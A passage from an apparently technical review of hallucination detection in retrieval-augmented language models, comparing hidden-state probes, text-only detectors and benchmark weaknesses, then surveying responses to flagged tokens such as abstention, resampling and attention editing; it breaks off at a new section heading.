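*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) gives the most sceptical assessment. It compares 22 methods for scoring whole answers, across six datasets and 12 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. However, it tests all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B. It tests four methods on the other 11 models, using two datasets, so the results on RAGTruth come from a single reader model.

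They object mainly to how researchers build datasets. In four of the six datasets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a false one, so the hidden states can reflect the wording of these answers regardless of what the model would have written. As a control, they compared the words of the false and reference answers without using a language model. This text-similarity baseline, TxtEmb, had an AUROC of 0.98 on *HaluEval* (2023), a dataset whose false answers ChatGPT was asked to write. It scored 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

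TxtEmb can't serve as a monitor because it needs a reference answer, which a monitor in use doesn't have. Its score shows only that the label can be predicted from the wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, DRIFT, provides more direct evidence. It averages the hidden states over the answer at each of four layers and passes the differences between these averages to a logistic regression. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but only 0.62 on answers that Llama-3.3-70B wrote itself.

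Hussain and Kantarcioglu therefore give most weight to RAGTruth and HaluBench, two datasets they regard as free of this problem. The table lists AUROCs for selected methods.

| Method | HaluEval | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TxtEmb (text only) | 0.98 | 0.77 | – |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
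| Average log-probability | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| PRISM (a supervised probe) | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The paper concludes that every method falls between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and that only supervised probes such as SAPLMA and DRIFT detect errors reliably on HaluBench. Its results table contradicts the first claim, because PRISM scored 0.39 and activation variance, which generates ten answers and measures how much their hidden states vary, scored 0.78. The paper also gives DRIFT's AUROC on the medical dataset as 0.55 in one table, 0.89 in another and 0.40 in a third. TxtEmb's score on HaluBench is about 0.50 in one diagram but 0.77 in the results table. Relying on any single number from the paper would be unwise.

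The second claim depends on how HaluBench's wrong answers were produced. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe them as freely generated, with labels from an automated judge. But *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024), which introduced HaluBench, reports that for four of the benchmark's six sources, GPT-4o changed correct reference answers as little as possible to make them conflict with the context. In one example, a football report mentions a 42-yard field goal by the Chiefs and a 41-yard one by the Rams. The question is which team scored the longest field goal, and the wrong answer is "Rams".

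These four sources supply about 4,000 of HaluBench's roughly 15,000 examples. Another 10,000 come from HaluEval, whose wrong answers are also synthetic. Only the 900 examples from RAGTruth are ordinary model output, and 160 of those contain an error. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 examples from HaluBench, and a random sample of that size would include about 30 from RAGTruth.

The probes' score of 0.91 on HaluBench may therefore come from the same kind of flaw that the paper criticises elsewhere. A probe could learn to distinguish reference answers from text that GPT-4o or ChatGPT had altered or invented. CH-Wang and colleagues' experiments showed that success on artificial errors is weak evidence of success on natural ones. Two details in PARALLAX fit this explanation. Detection on HaluBench was about as good with 20 training examples as with 400, which suggests a very obvious cue. DRIFT,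 when trained on HaluEval, reached an AUROC of 0.73 on HaluBench, its best result on a dataset it had not trained on, although about two-thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval.

### Why do the results on RAGTruth disagree?

SAPLMA scored 0.81 to 0.89 on RAGTruth's answers in one paper and 0.46 in the other. The set-ups differ in several ways.

| | Furumai and colleagues | Hussain and Kantarcioglu |
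|---|---|---|
| Training answers | 4,530 | 400 |
| Test answers | 900 | 100 |
| Tasks | questions | questions and news |
| Generators | all six | not stated |
| Reader models | three, with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Llama-3.3-70B, compressed to 4 bits per weight |
| SAPLMA's classifier | three-layer network | logistic regression |

Neither paper varied these factors one at a time on RAGTruth, so most explanations are conjectures. But bad luck with a small test set can't explain a score of 0.46, because a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.81 would almost never score that low on 100 answers, about 31 of them inconsistent. Guessing on such a test set will usually score between 0.38 and 0.62, so most of PARALLAX's results on RAGTruth are indistinguishable from guessing.

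**Averaging over the answer** cannot explain SAPLMA's low score either, because the version in PARALLAX reads only the last token. Averaging may have hurt DRIFT, though this is conjecture. RAGTruth's answers to questions average 119 words, so a five-word error makes up only about 4% of the average that DRIFT uses.

The small training set is a more plausible explanation, though also a conjecture. The 400 training answers include only about 120 inconsistent ones, while each of Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states has 8,192 numbers. With so few examples, a probe can easily find a combination of numbers that separates them by coincidence. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, performance on RAGTruth was still unstable with all 400 training answers.

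**The choice of tasks** may contribute a little. Dubanowska and colleagues found that SAPLMA scored lower on Mistral-7B's summaries (0.70) than on its answers to questions (0.89), so adding news could lower the score, though it should not fall to chance. This too is a conjecture, because nobody has tested it on PARALLAX's sample.

Quantisation, the compression of the model's weights, seems a less likely cause. SAPLMA scored 0.91 on HaluBench and 0.75 on TruthfulQA with the same compressed model, so the hidden states still contained usable information. Compression might have removed a subtler signal that matters on RAGTruth, but this is conjecture until someone tests the model at full precision.

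**Recognising which model wrote an answer** could have raised the scores in Furumai and colleagues' test. The counts show that this shortcut exists, but it is conjecture that SAPLMA used it. If PARALLAX's 500 answers all came from one model, the shortcut was not available there. Even if SAPLMA did use it, it would explain only part of the gap, because knowing the model perfectly gives a score of 0.73.

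The answers and labels may also have been mismatched. Llama-3.3-70B wrote none of the answers that RAGTruth's annotators marked, so it should have served only as a reader model. But PARALLAX describes RAGTruth as a dataset for which "the model" responds freely. If Llama-3.3-70B had written new answers and the researchers had kept the old labels, every supervised probe would score near chance. This is also a conjecture, which the published description neither confirms nor rules out.

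The other evidence favours Furumai and colleagues on the main point. Ridder and colleagues obtained 0.88 with Lookback Lens and 0.87 with a probe not trained on RAGTruth, and Dubanowska and colleagues obtained 0.89 with SAPLMA on one generator. These scores indicate that hidden states and attention weights contain information about which of RAGTruth's answers are inconsistent. The papers' results agree much more closely for methods that use no labels. HaloScope scored 0.51 in PARALLAX and 0.54 in Ridder and colleagues' test, and likelihood scored 0.52 in PARALLAX and 0.52 to 0.61 in Furumai and colleagues' test.

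### Performance on new data

A company that installs a monitor will use it on its own documents, so testing the monitor on the same dataset it was trained on is too easy. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) reported that hidden-state detectors struggled to generalise between a dataset with supplied passages and one without. Some loss of accuracy was to be expected, because the first dataset tests faithfulness and the second tests factuality.

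Dubanowska and colleagues tried a transfer that should have been easier, from RAGTruth to SQuAD, where the model also answers questions from a passage. The table gives AUROCs on SQuAD for Llama-2-7B.

| Method | Trained or tuned on SQuAD | Trained or tuned on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Classifier on sparse autoencoder features | 0.67 | 0.48 |
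| SAPLMA | – | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Nothing the first three had learned carried over. ReDeEP did not work on SQuAD even with settings chosen for SQuAD, so it had no performance there to lose. Its settings did matter on Dolly, another dataset with supplied passages. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.62 on Dolly with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth.

The study may exaggerate the failure for two reasons. First, some of its AUROCs seem to be computed from yes-or-no verdicts instead of the underlying scores. The autoencoder classifier, for example, has an AUROC of exactly 0.5000 whenever it flags every answer. A badly placed threshold then looks like a complete inability to rank answers. This doesn't explain SAPLMA's result on SQuAD, where it flagged every answer but has an AUROC of 0.55. Verdicts alone would have given 0.5, so that figure must come from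 the scores, and the ranking itself must have been poor. Second, the labels mean different things on the two datasets, because RAGTruth's annotators checked each answer against the passage, whereas on SQuAD, Llama-3-70B compared it with a reference answer.

Ridder and colleagues report much more encouraging results for RAGognizer, which trains its probe together with low-rank adapters in the model, so that training also changes the hidden states to make errors easier to separate. On single tokens, its AUROC was 0.93 on its own dataset, 0.90 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.77 on HDM-Bench.

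Several things could explain why RAGognizer transfers better. It learned from token labels, whereas Dubanowska and colleagues' classifiers learned from labels for whole answers. Its training errors occurred naturally and came from about 7,400 answers. The two datasets are also similar in that both contain answers Llama-2-7B and a Mistral-7B model gave to questions, so a tendency to flag text in Llama-2-7B's style would carry over from one to the other. The drop to 0.77 on HDM-Bench may be a better guide to performance on unfamiliar text.

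Ridder and colleagues also tested a case that is difficult in theory for monitors that subtract one kind of reliance from another. They used ConflictQA questions about popular subjects, whose answers the models had probably learned in training. RAGognizer's AUROC for whole answers was 0.94 when the supplied context contradicted the usual answer and 0.96 when it agreed, so agreement between memory and the document did not make this probe less accurate. Perplexity alone scored 0.83 and 0.81 in the same two conditions, so the questions were fairly easy. Without any context, RAGognizer's AUROC fell to 0.69, as expected of a probe trained to detect conflicts with a document.

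### What the labels measure

Every score also depends on the people or models that label the errors. Suppose 56 of 1,000 tokens really conflict with the context, and annotators miss a fifth of them and wrongly mark 1% of the rest. A monitor that found every conflict and raised no false alarms would have an AUROC of only 0.91 against these labels. A classifier trained on the same annotators' work could score higher than this perfect monitor by learning their usual mistakes. A difference of 0.02 between two monitors near 0.93 may therefore be weak evidence of which one is better at finding errors.

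Token-level scores on HalluRAG measure how well a monitor finds flagged sentences, because GPT-4o labelled whole sentences and Furumai and colleagues marked every token in a flagged sentence as inconsistent. If "It closes at 5 pm and has free parking" were flagged, even "It" would count as an error. Scores on this dataset are also hard to compare across papers, because Yeh and colleagues left out questions that can't be answered from the passages, while Furumai and colleagues kept them.

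One person checked 100 of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had labelled for Ridder and colleagues' dataset, judging each answer as a whole. Gemini's labels had an F1 of 0.95 against those judgements, but this does not show that Gemini marked the right words. RAGognizer's score of 0.90 on RAGTruth, where people marked the spans, is better evidence that the labels are reasonably good.

These tests show little about the leading models of late 2026. The reader models in Furumai and colleagues' comparison have at most 8 billion parameters, and RAGognizer's main version has 4 billion. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still tests on RAGTruth's answers, which date from 2023, and scores only whole answers. Of the six models that wrote those answers, GPT-4 was the most accurate on questions, but it contributed only 150 or so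 test answers to the question set. At GPT-4's overall error rate, about seven of these would be inconsistent, and a monitor could miss all seven with little effect on its score.

The comparisons also don't show how well monitors detect contradictions. RAGTruth's labels distinguish contradicted from unsupported spans, but Furumai, Ridder, Dubanowska, Hussain and their colleagues all merge the two. If 80% of inconsistent tokens were unsupported, and a monitor detected these with an AUROC of 0.97 but the contradicted ones with only 0.75, its overall AUROC would be 0.93, as good as CORTEX's. Such a monitor would reliably flag "free parking" but often miss the "5" in "It closes at 5 pm". Since the labels already exist, researchers could report the two scores separately with little extra work.

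### Reasoning in several steps

Models increasingly reason at length before they answer, and any step can contain an error. Suppose the context includes a clinic's page that gives its closing time as 6 pm, and a patient finishes work at 7 pm. The model reasons: "The clinic closes at 5 pm. The patient finishes work at 7 pm. So the patient cannot go after work." The first step contradicts the context, but the conclusion is right.

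Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, found that models often reach the correct answer despite unfaithful steps in their reasoning. They collected reasoning by ten models on four sets of questions, two that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages and two from logical reasoning exams. Annotators judged whether each of 2,044 steps, from 437 pieces of reasoning, was supported by the supplied text or followed from it. Of the pieces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. Labelling an answer by comparing its conclusion with a reference, as Dubanowska and colleagues did on SQuAD, would count all of these as free of error.

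Pham and colleagues chose reasoning on which three language-model judges disagreed, so the share of faulty steps is not typical and the test is hard. Gemini-3.1-Pro did best of the models they asked to find the faulty steps, with an average F1 of 0.81. Flagging every step would give about 0.55. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two of the reader models in Furumai and colleagues' comparison, scored below that, at 0.46 and 0.50. Fine-tuning on 6,915 other examples labelled by language models raised their scores to 0.66 and 0.71. Small models can therefore learn to recognise many of these errors, even though they rarely report them when simply asked.

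GRACE also labels the kind of error, with separate categories for contradicted and unsupported steps. Gemini-3.1-Pro identified the category with an F1 of 0.72. A monitor that measures reliance on the context would have difficulty with some categories, such as errors where the model attaches a fact from the passage to the wrong person or thing. Pham and colleagues tested only models that read the text, but a reader model could process the same 2,044 steps. This would be the first test of internal-state monitors on human-labelled reasoning of this kind.

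## Do internal states reveal more than the text does?

A monitor doesn't obviously need internal states to catch the "5" in "It closes at 5 pm". The clinic's page and the answer are both available as text, so a separate program could compare them. The hidden states don't even contain anything that the text and the model's weights leave open:

hidden states = fixed function of (weights, prompt, answer)

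As CH-Wang and colleagues note, anyone who has the model can reconstruct its internal states from the prompt and the answer by forced decoding. This works even if the model's output was sampled randomly, because the answer contains the sampled tokens.

Internal states could still help by representing the mismatch in a form that a small classifier can learn from few labelled examples. They might also help because they depend on the generator's weights, which determine the closing time it would have produced without the page. Another model can't infer that time from the text.

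A study can show that internal states help if a monitor that uses them beats the best text-only detector on the same answers, with the same labels and a similar classifier, or if adding them to a text-only detector improves it. To show that the generator's weights matter, a study needs to compare a monitor that uses the generator's states with one that uses another model's states on the same answers.

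### Detectors that read only the text

LettuceDetect, by Kovács and Recski (2025), is the usual text-only baseline. It feeds the context, question and answer into ModernBERT, a transformer encoder in which each token can attend to both earlier and later tokens. Kovács and Recski trained it on RAGTruth to label each answer token as supported or not. The larger version has 396 million parameters.

vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, which adds two steps to a detector of this kind. First, a classifier filters out prompts that need no checking, such as requests for a poem. The detector then marks suspicious spans in the remaining responses, and an entailment model judges whether the context supports each span, contradicts it or does neither. HaluGate drops the supported spans as false alarms. The detector alone has an F1 of 0.59. vLLM also trained a single model to both detect errors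 and classify them, but its F1 was only 0.22.

*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) masks one answer token at a time and uses an encoder to find the source token that best matches the masked position. If the match is poor, the method marks the answer token as inconsistent. A good match also shows the reader where to look in the source. The method found 83% of the inconsistent text in RAGTruth's answers to questions, compared with 62% for LettuceDetect, but raised many more false alarms. Its F1 was 0.55 on questions and 0.40 on summaries, compared with LettuceDetect's 0.64 and 0.45.

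In a manual check of 700 words, the method flagged 59 of 71 unsupported words but only 9 of 41 contradicted ones. Much of this gap is probably due to the mask, which hides whether the answer says "5" or "6", so both get the same score if the rest of the answer is the same. CH-Wang and colleagues also found that, in summaries with artificial errors, contradictions were harder for probes to detect than unsupported content at every layer.

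Itkin's detector computes 33 numbers for each word. Twenty describe the text itself, such as whether the word occurs in the source and how many new words have appeared recently. Seven come from an entailment model, and six come from the probabilities of TinyLlama, a small language model used as a reader. A bidirectional recurrent network then processes the whole sequence. The detector's AUROC on RAGTruth is 0.840. In a single run, the twenty text features alone did nearly as well as all 33, scoring 0.832 compared with 0.845.

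On RAGTruth's questions, this detector scores 0.887, about the same as SAPLMA in Furumai and colleagues' tests on single tokens and somewhat below CORTEX. The set-ups differ, but a detector without access to hidden states is competitive with a standard probe.

Weak text-only baselines can make internal states look better than they are. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) tested small detectors on HaluEval's artificial errors. On summaries, all of the detectors did little better than guessing, partly because the entailment model received only the first 800 characters of each article, while the median article had 3,458. The same model's AUROC rose from 0.567 to 0.683 when it compared every sentence of the summary with every part of the article.

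### How much comes from the classifier?

Itkin also tested the lookback ratios of Chuang and colleagues, which compare a head's attention to the context with its attention to the answer. He used answers from RAGTruth's four open models, with Qwen3-14B as the reader model.

| Input | Classifier | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | logistic regression, one word at a time | 0.726 | 0.187 |
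| Lookback ratios | recurrent network | 0.838 | 0.368 |
| Itkin's 33 features | recurrent network | 0.819 | 0.298 |
| Both | recurrent network | 0.866 | 0.425 |

Replacing the classifier raised the AUROC by 0.11, while using attention ratios instead of text features raised it by only 0.02, not much more than the variation between runs. The gain in average precision from the attention ratios was larger. The choice of reader model also mattered little, since ratios from TinyLlama, which is less than a tenth the size of Qwen3-14B, scored 0.822 with the same network.

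The recurrent network helped the text features just as much. On the full dataset, they scored 0.730 with logistic regression, 0.765 with a non-recurrent network of similar size to the recurrent one, and 0.791 with the recurrent network when the words in each answer were shuffled. With the words in their original order, the recurrent network scored 0.840. Nearly half of the gain over logistic regression therefore came from word order, which fits the tendency of errors to come in runs.

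A paper that uses a sequence model for its own monitor but scores the baselines one word at a time may therefore attribute to internal signals a gain that came from neighbouring words. This problem also came up earlier with the smoothing step in CORTEX. The last row of the table is better evidence for internal signals, because the same classifier did better with the attention ratios added than with the text features alone. But a stronger text-only model might have extracted the same information from the text.

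### The generator's states and a reader's states

Papers often conflate two claims. The first is that the generator's internal states reflect its own departure from the context. The second is that any capable model that reads both the context and the answer will form states from which a probe can detect the mismatch. Studies that feed finished answers to a reader model, as Furumai and colleagues did with CORTEX, can support only the second claim.

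A probe on a reader model is similar to a text-only detector such as LettuceDetect. Both need only the prompt and the answer, and both compute hidden states and classify them. The main difference is that LettuceDetect trains its whole encoder for the task, whereas a probe usually leaves a larger model unchanged and trains only a small classifier.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, compared internal states with text on the same 2,700 RAGTruth answers. They averaged a reader model's middle-layer hidden states over each answer and trained a logistic regression on the averages. The table gives AUROCs for whole answers, with Qwen2.5-14B as the reader model.

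| Task | LettuceDetect (large) | Probe on the reader model |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.897 | 0.880 |
| Questions | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| News summaries | 0.746 | 0.838 |
| All answers together | 0.864 | 0.894 |

The probe's advantage comes almost entirely from summaries. Averaging its scores with LettuceDetect's raised the overall AUROC to 0.924, so the two detectors make partly different mistakes. However, the reader model has about 35 times as many parameters as LettuceDetect, and a text-only detector of that size might match the probe. The probe also had a lower F1 than LettuceDetect at the default threshold of 0.5 (0.763 against 0.792).

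The labels seem to matter more than access to hidden states. MiniCheck, an entailment model not trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.663 on these answers. Asking the reader models directly whether an answer contained anything unsupported gave 0.418 to 0.728, far below the probes on the same models. Rathmayr and colleagues take this as a sign that hidden states contain information missing from the model's verdict. But the probes were trained on 15,090 labelled answers, while the direct question used one untuned prompt.

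CH-Wang and colleagues created artificial errors by altering the context, and probes on Llama-2-13B detected them very reliably. This result gives the claim about readers more support. People, not Llama, had written all the responses, both faithful and unfaithful, so style would have been little help in telling them apart. However, the altered contexts may have had recognisable quirks.

There is much less evidence that the generator has an advantage over a reader. CH-Wang and colleagues found no advantage when they compared three sizes of Llama-2, but this is a weak test because these models probably share much of their parametric knowledge. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test the generators' own states.

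Itkin tested the hidden states of two generators, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and got poor results. With the recurrent network, these states gave AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.63 for single words, while his text features gave 0.77 and 0.83 on the same answers. He also tried all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B separately, and the best reached 0.59 on a smaller test set. He concludes that a generator's states do not reliably encode its errors.

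That conclusion seems too strong. Adding the hidden states to Itkin's text features lowered the scores to 0.75 and 0.79, which suggests that the network overfitted the 16,384 extra numbers per word. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe also overfitted when its flexibility was not limited, ranking the training answers almost perfectly but scoring only 0.79 to 0.85 on new ones. Mistral-7B's own states worked well when Dubanowska and colleagues tested them on whole answers to questions. Itkin also did not test a reader model's hidden states in the same way, so his result cannot show whether the generator's are better or worse.

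The most careful comparison uses questions without documents. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage. But the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe on the other model's states could do well by predicting whether that other model would be right.

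Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, a model's own states did better for all three models on all three factual datasets. The advantage was small, about 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC when the comparison included a larger model, Qwen3-32B. There was no advantage in mathematics.

Two other studies of correctness had similar results. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which of each other's answers were correct, and Qwen did this for Llama's answers at least as well as Llama did. Here too, agreement between the models could have hidden a small advantage in predicting their own correctness. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on five models detected fabricated entities in each other's text nearly as well as in their own, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. Probes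 on larger models did better regardless of which model had written the text.

The mathematics result may be the better guide to faithfulness. Whether a model recalls an obscure fact depends on its own weights, but any reader can see how difficult a mathematical problem is, or that "5 pm" conflicts with the clinic's page. This is conjecture, because Ashuach and colleagues gave their models no documents. Researchers could easily adapt this method by giving two models the same documents, keeping the prompts where only one model contradicts the document, and comparing probes on both models' states. None of these studies has done so.

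### Do probes detect errors or recall?

A probe with a high score may be detecting something that merely accompanies errors. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling parametric knowledge, not whether the output is true. They had models complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of" without giving them a document to consult. A model might wrongly write "Chicago" because Obama's name and the city often occur together in its training data, and the same kind of association produces correct answers.

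To find such errors, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and "unassociated" otherwise. The table shows how well two signals from LLaMA-3-8B separated each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
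|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Associated errors made up 16% of all errors, but about 29% of errors about the most popular subjects. A test set full of obscure names would therefore make a probe look better than it is on the topics people ask about most.

The sorting rule weakens this result because it selects wrong answers that depend on the name in much the same way as correct ones, which builds in some similarity between their hidden states. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but they found the same similarity when they disturbed the hidden states of the name and of the last token. An AUROC of 0.69 is also well above guessing, so the probe detects something beyond the strength of recall, or at least beyond their measure of it.

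*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports more encouraging results. Using a probe to choose among several sampled answers to each question improved accuracy on every task, most of all where the model had shown no preference for the right answer. Hidden states can therefore contain information about the right answer that the model's usual output does not reflect. But the probe might have been detecting a faint recall of the right answer, so the finding does not refute Cheang and colleagues.

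In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) examine the related idea that models are uncertain when they make errors. They took questions that a model answered correctly every time and put them in a new setting, for instance after a message from a child asking for help with a school project. The model then got some of the questions wrong, and it was highly certain of 10% to 40% of these wrong answers. The same confident errors recurred across settings far more often than expected by chance. This is a problem for monitors based on probability or entropy. The result is less informative about probes, which Simhi and colleagues did not test.

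Their warning probably applies to faithfulness too, because a model can also be certain of an answer that overrides its context, although nobody in these studies measured how often this happens. The argument of Cheang and colleagues applies less well. A model without a document has nothing to check "Chicago" against, but when the clinic's page is in the prompt, attention heads can bring the "6" to the position of the "5", and the hidden state can reflect the conflict even if the model recalled "5" with confidence.

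The RAGLens feature for unsupported numbers gives some evidence that this happens. In a few selected examples, it became much less active when Xiong and colleagues edited the passage to agree with the answer. The answer and the model's weights stayed the same, so the drop would be hard to explain if the feature tracked only recall. A faithfulness probe could still rely partly on recall.

### The case for monitoring the generator anyway

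A probe on the generator can be useful even if it is no more accurate than a text-only detector, because the generator already computes the hidden states and a linear probe adds only one small calculation per token, however long the document is. Rathmayr and colleagues measured that LettuceDetect takes 81 ms to process a RAGTruth answer with its context, which is fast enough for one check at the end. But because its tokens attend in both directions, it has to reprocess everything whenever the answer grows, and checking after each of 129 words would take about ten seconds. Each check also takes longer with longer documents. vLLM reports that HaluGate's detector takes about 125 ms with 4,000 tokens of context and 365 ms with 16,000.

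A probe on the generator requires access to the generator's hidden states, so it can't be used with models behind a closed service, and each new generator needs a new probe. A reader model avoids both problems. In the tests by Rathmayr and colleagues, leaving a generator out of the training data lowered the AUROC of the reader's probe by at most about 0.02. But a service has to host the reader, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters in those tests, and run it on every answer. A company that already runs its own generator can avoid running a second model by using a probe on the generator, which adds only a few thousand weights.

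## What can be done once a token is flagged?

When a detector flags the "5" in "It closes at 5 pm", it does not supply the right time, but a service can warn the reader, stop the model, make it try again, or change how it computes the next token. Developers can also retrain the model to make fewer such errors. Interventions that change more can do more harm when the flag is false.

| Response | Effect on the wrong "5" | Risk if the model had correctly written "6" |
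|---|---|---|
| Mark the text | the reader sees the "5" highlighted and checks the page | an unnecessary check |
| Stop or abstain | the reader gets "I don't know" | the reader loses a correct answer |
| Resample | the model tries other continuations, perhaps with "6" | a wrong time may replace the right one |
| Edit the computation | the model repeats the step with its attention or layers altered | the edit may garble the text |
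| Retrain | the model becomes less likely to write "5" in future | the model may refuse questions it could answer |

### Marking the text

Obeso and colleagues shade each token according to its probe score and leave tokens below 0.4 unshaded. In one legal text, the shading also covered a whole fabricated phrase, "at his residence in San Diego". A patient who saw the "5" shaded could check the clinic's page, and Yamada and Arase's alignment method could point to the right line. Readers who see many false alarms will probably start to ignore the shading, but the shading doesn't change the answer.

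### Stopping or leaving something out

Obeso and colleagues also tested a system that stops the model as soon as any token's score passes a threshold and replies "I don't know" instead. They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without documents, so the test concerns factuality. With a threshold of 0.5, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Multiplying these figures gives the number of correct and wrong answers per 100 questions:

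| Model | Correct answers: without / with monitor | Wrong answers: without / with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2 / 9.6 | 54.9 / 9.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5 / 2.9 | 24.0 / 4.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 / 2.1 | 54.4 / 7.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4 / 1.3 | 75.0 / 9.9 |

For Llama-3.3-70B, the monitor removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones, losing 11.6 correct answers for every 45.4 errors it avoided. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. Obeso and colleagues still consider the loss too large for users who expect answers to be helpful as well as accurate.

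"I don't know" is a poor replacement for the wrong closing time, "5", because the clinic's page gives the correct time. It is a better replacement for "free parking", because the page doesn't mention parking. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, argues for partial answers, so if a document gives an event's location but not its date, the model should state the location and withhold only the date. A good reply to the patient would be "It closes at 6 pm. The page doesn't mention parking."

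Conformal factuality, one of the methods Huang reviews, splits a finished answer into claims, scores each one, and deletes those that fall below a threshold chosen on labelled examples. Its reliability guarantee holds on average over answers similar to those examples, not for each answer. It could delete "free parking" and the wrong closing time, but it could not correct the time.

### Trying another continuation

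To get "6" instead of silence, the model has to write something else. Chuang and colleagues built a method for this, Lookback Lens guided decoding, which works as follows:

1. The model samples eight possible continuations of the text so far, each eight tokens long.
2. For each continuation, the detector averages every head's lookback ratio, which compares attention to the context with attention to the answer.
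3. From these averages, it estimates the probability that the continuation is faithful.
4. The program keeps the continuation with the highest estimate and returns to step 1 until the answer is complete.

After "It", one continuation might start with "closes at 5 pm" and another with "closes at 6 pm". The program only has to rank them, so it needs no alarm threshold.

Chuang and colleagues trained the detector on Llama-2-7B's news summaries and tested it on 1,000 articles from XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries. GPT-4o judged 49.0% of the model's ordinary summaries correct, compared with 58.6% of the guided ones. The paper reports this difference of 9.6 percentage points as a "9.6%" reduction, but the number of summaries with an error fell by 18.8%, from 510 to 414. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 74.2%.

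Drawing more samples does not explain the Lookback Lens gain on XSum. When probes on hidden states chose among the continuations, only 47.5% to 48.9% of the summaries were correct, no better than without guidance. These probes had detected errors better than Lookback Lens did on summaries similar to their training data, so a monitor that detects errors well on familiar data may not pick the best continuation on new data. Some of the Lookback Lens gain may reflect GPT-4o's biases, since it both labelled the training summaries and judged the results.

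Resampling can only find an answer that the model is reasonably likely to write. If each continuation has a 55% chance of containing "6", all eight will miss it only 0.2% of the time (0.45⁸). If the chance is 5%, because the model's training strongly favours "5", all eight will miss it 66% of the time. The extra samples also take time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*, measured 18.9 seconds per XSum summary, seven times as long as their own method took.

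Another option is to wait for the complete answer and rewrite only the flagged claims, though this can change the answer's intended meaning. Huang compares two editors, RARR and EFEC, given the same drafts and evidence. On drafts answering Natural Questions, the score for how well the evidence supported the text rose by 12.9 points with EFEC and 8.0 with RARR. However, EFEC fully preserved the draft's intended meaning in only 16% of cases, compared with 90% for RARR.

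### Changing the attention weights

Wang and colleagues' method, GAME (Guided Attention Map Editing), also works in chunks of eight tokens and scores them by their lookback ratios. It regenerates a chunk only if the score is too low, and it changes the attention weights before doing so. An attention head normally applies the softmax function to a raw score s for each token. GAME adds a further term:

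new weights = softmax(s + η × Δ × b)

The bias b is 1/i for the i-th token, so it is largest at the start of the text. η sets the strength of the edit. Δ is +1 for heads that should attend more to the context, −1 for heads that should attend less to it, and 0 for heads that GAME does not change. The sign of Δ depends on whether a higher lookback ratio in that head would raise the classifier's score. Because the classifier is a logistic regression, it matches the sign of the head's learned weight.

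The "6" is the 13th word of the clinic's page. With η and Δ both equal to 1, the bias multiplies the attention on it by exp(1/13), or 1.08, and the attention on the first word by exp(1), or 2.72, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. GAME therefore pulls attention towards the beginning of the page rather than towards the closing time. This may suit news articles, which usually put the main facts first.

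On XSum, GAME raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 59.0% for Llama-2-7B, but only from 50.4% to 52.3% for Phi-3-mini. Several variants did less well with Llama-2-7B, including pushing all heads in the same direction (53.9%) and spreading the bias evenly over the context (54.3%).

Wang and colleagues also provide direct evidence that false alarms can damage correct text. On Natural Questions, raising the threshold improved accuracy at first because GAME regenerated more of the faulty chunks, but raising it further lowered accuracy because GAME began to replace good ones. If no new attempt passes the threshold, GAME keeps the chunk with the highest score, which limits the damage as long as the classifier ranks the correct version first. When the edit strength η was above 2, the model wrote nonsense.

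### Reweighting heads and feed-forward layers

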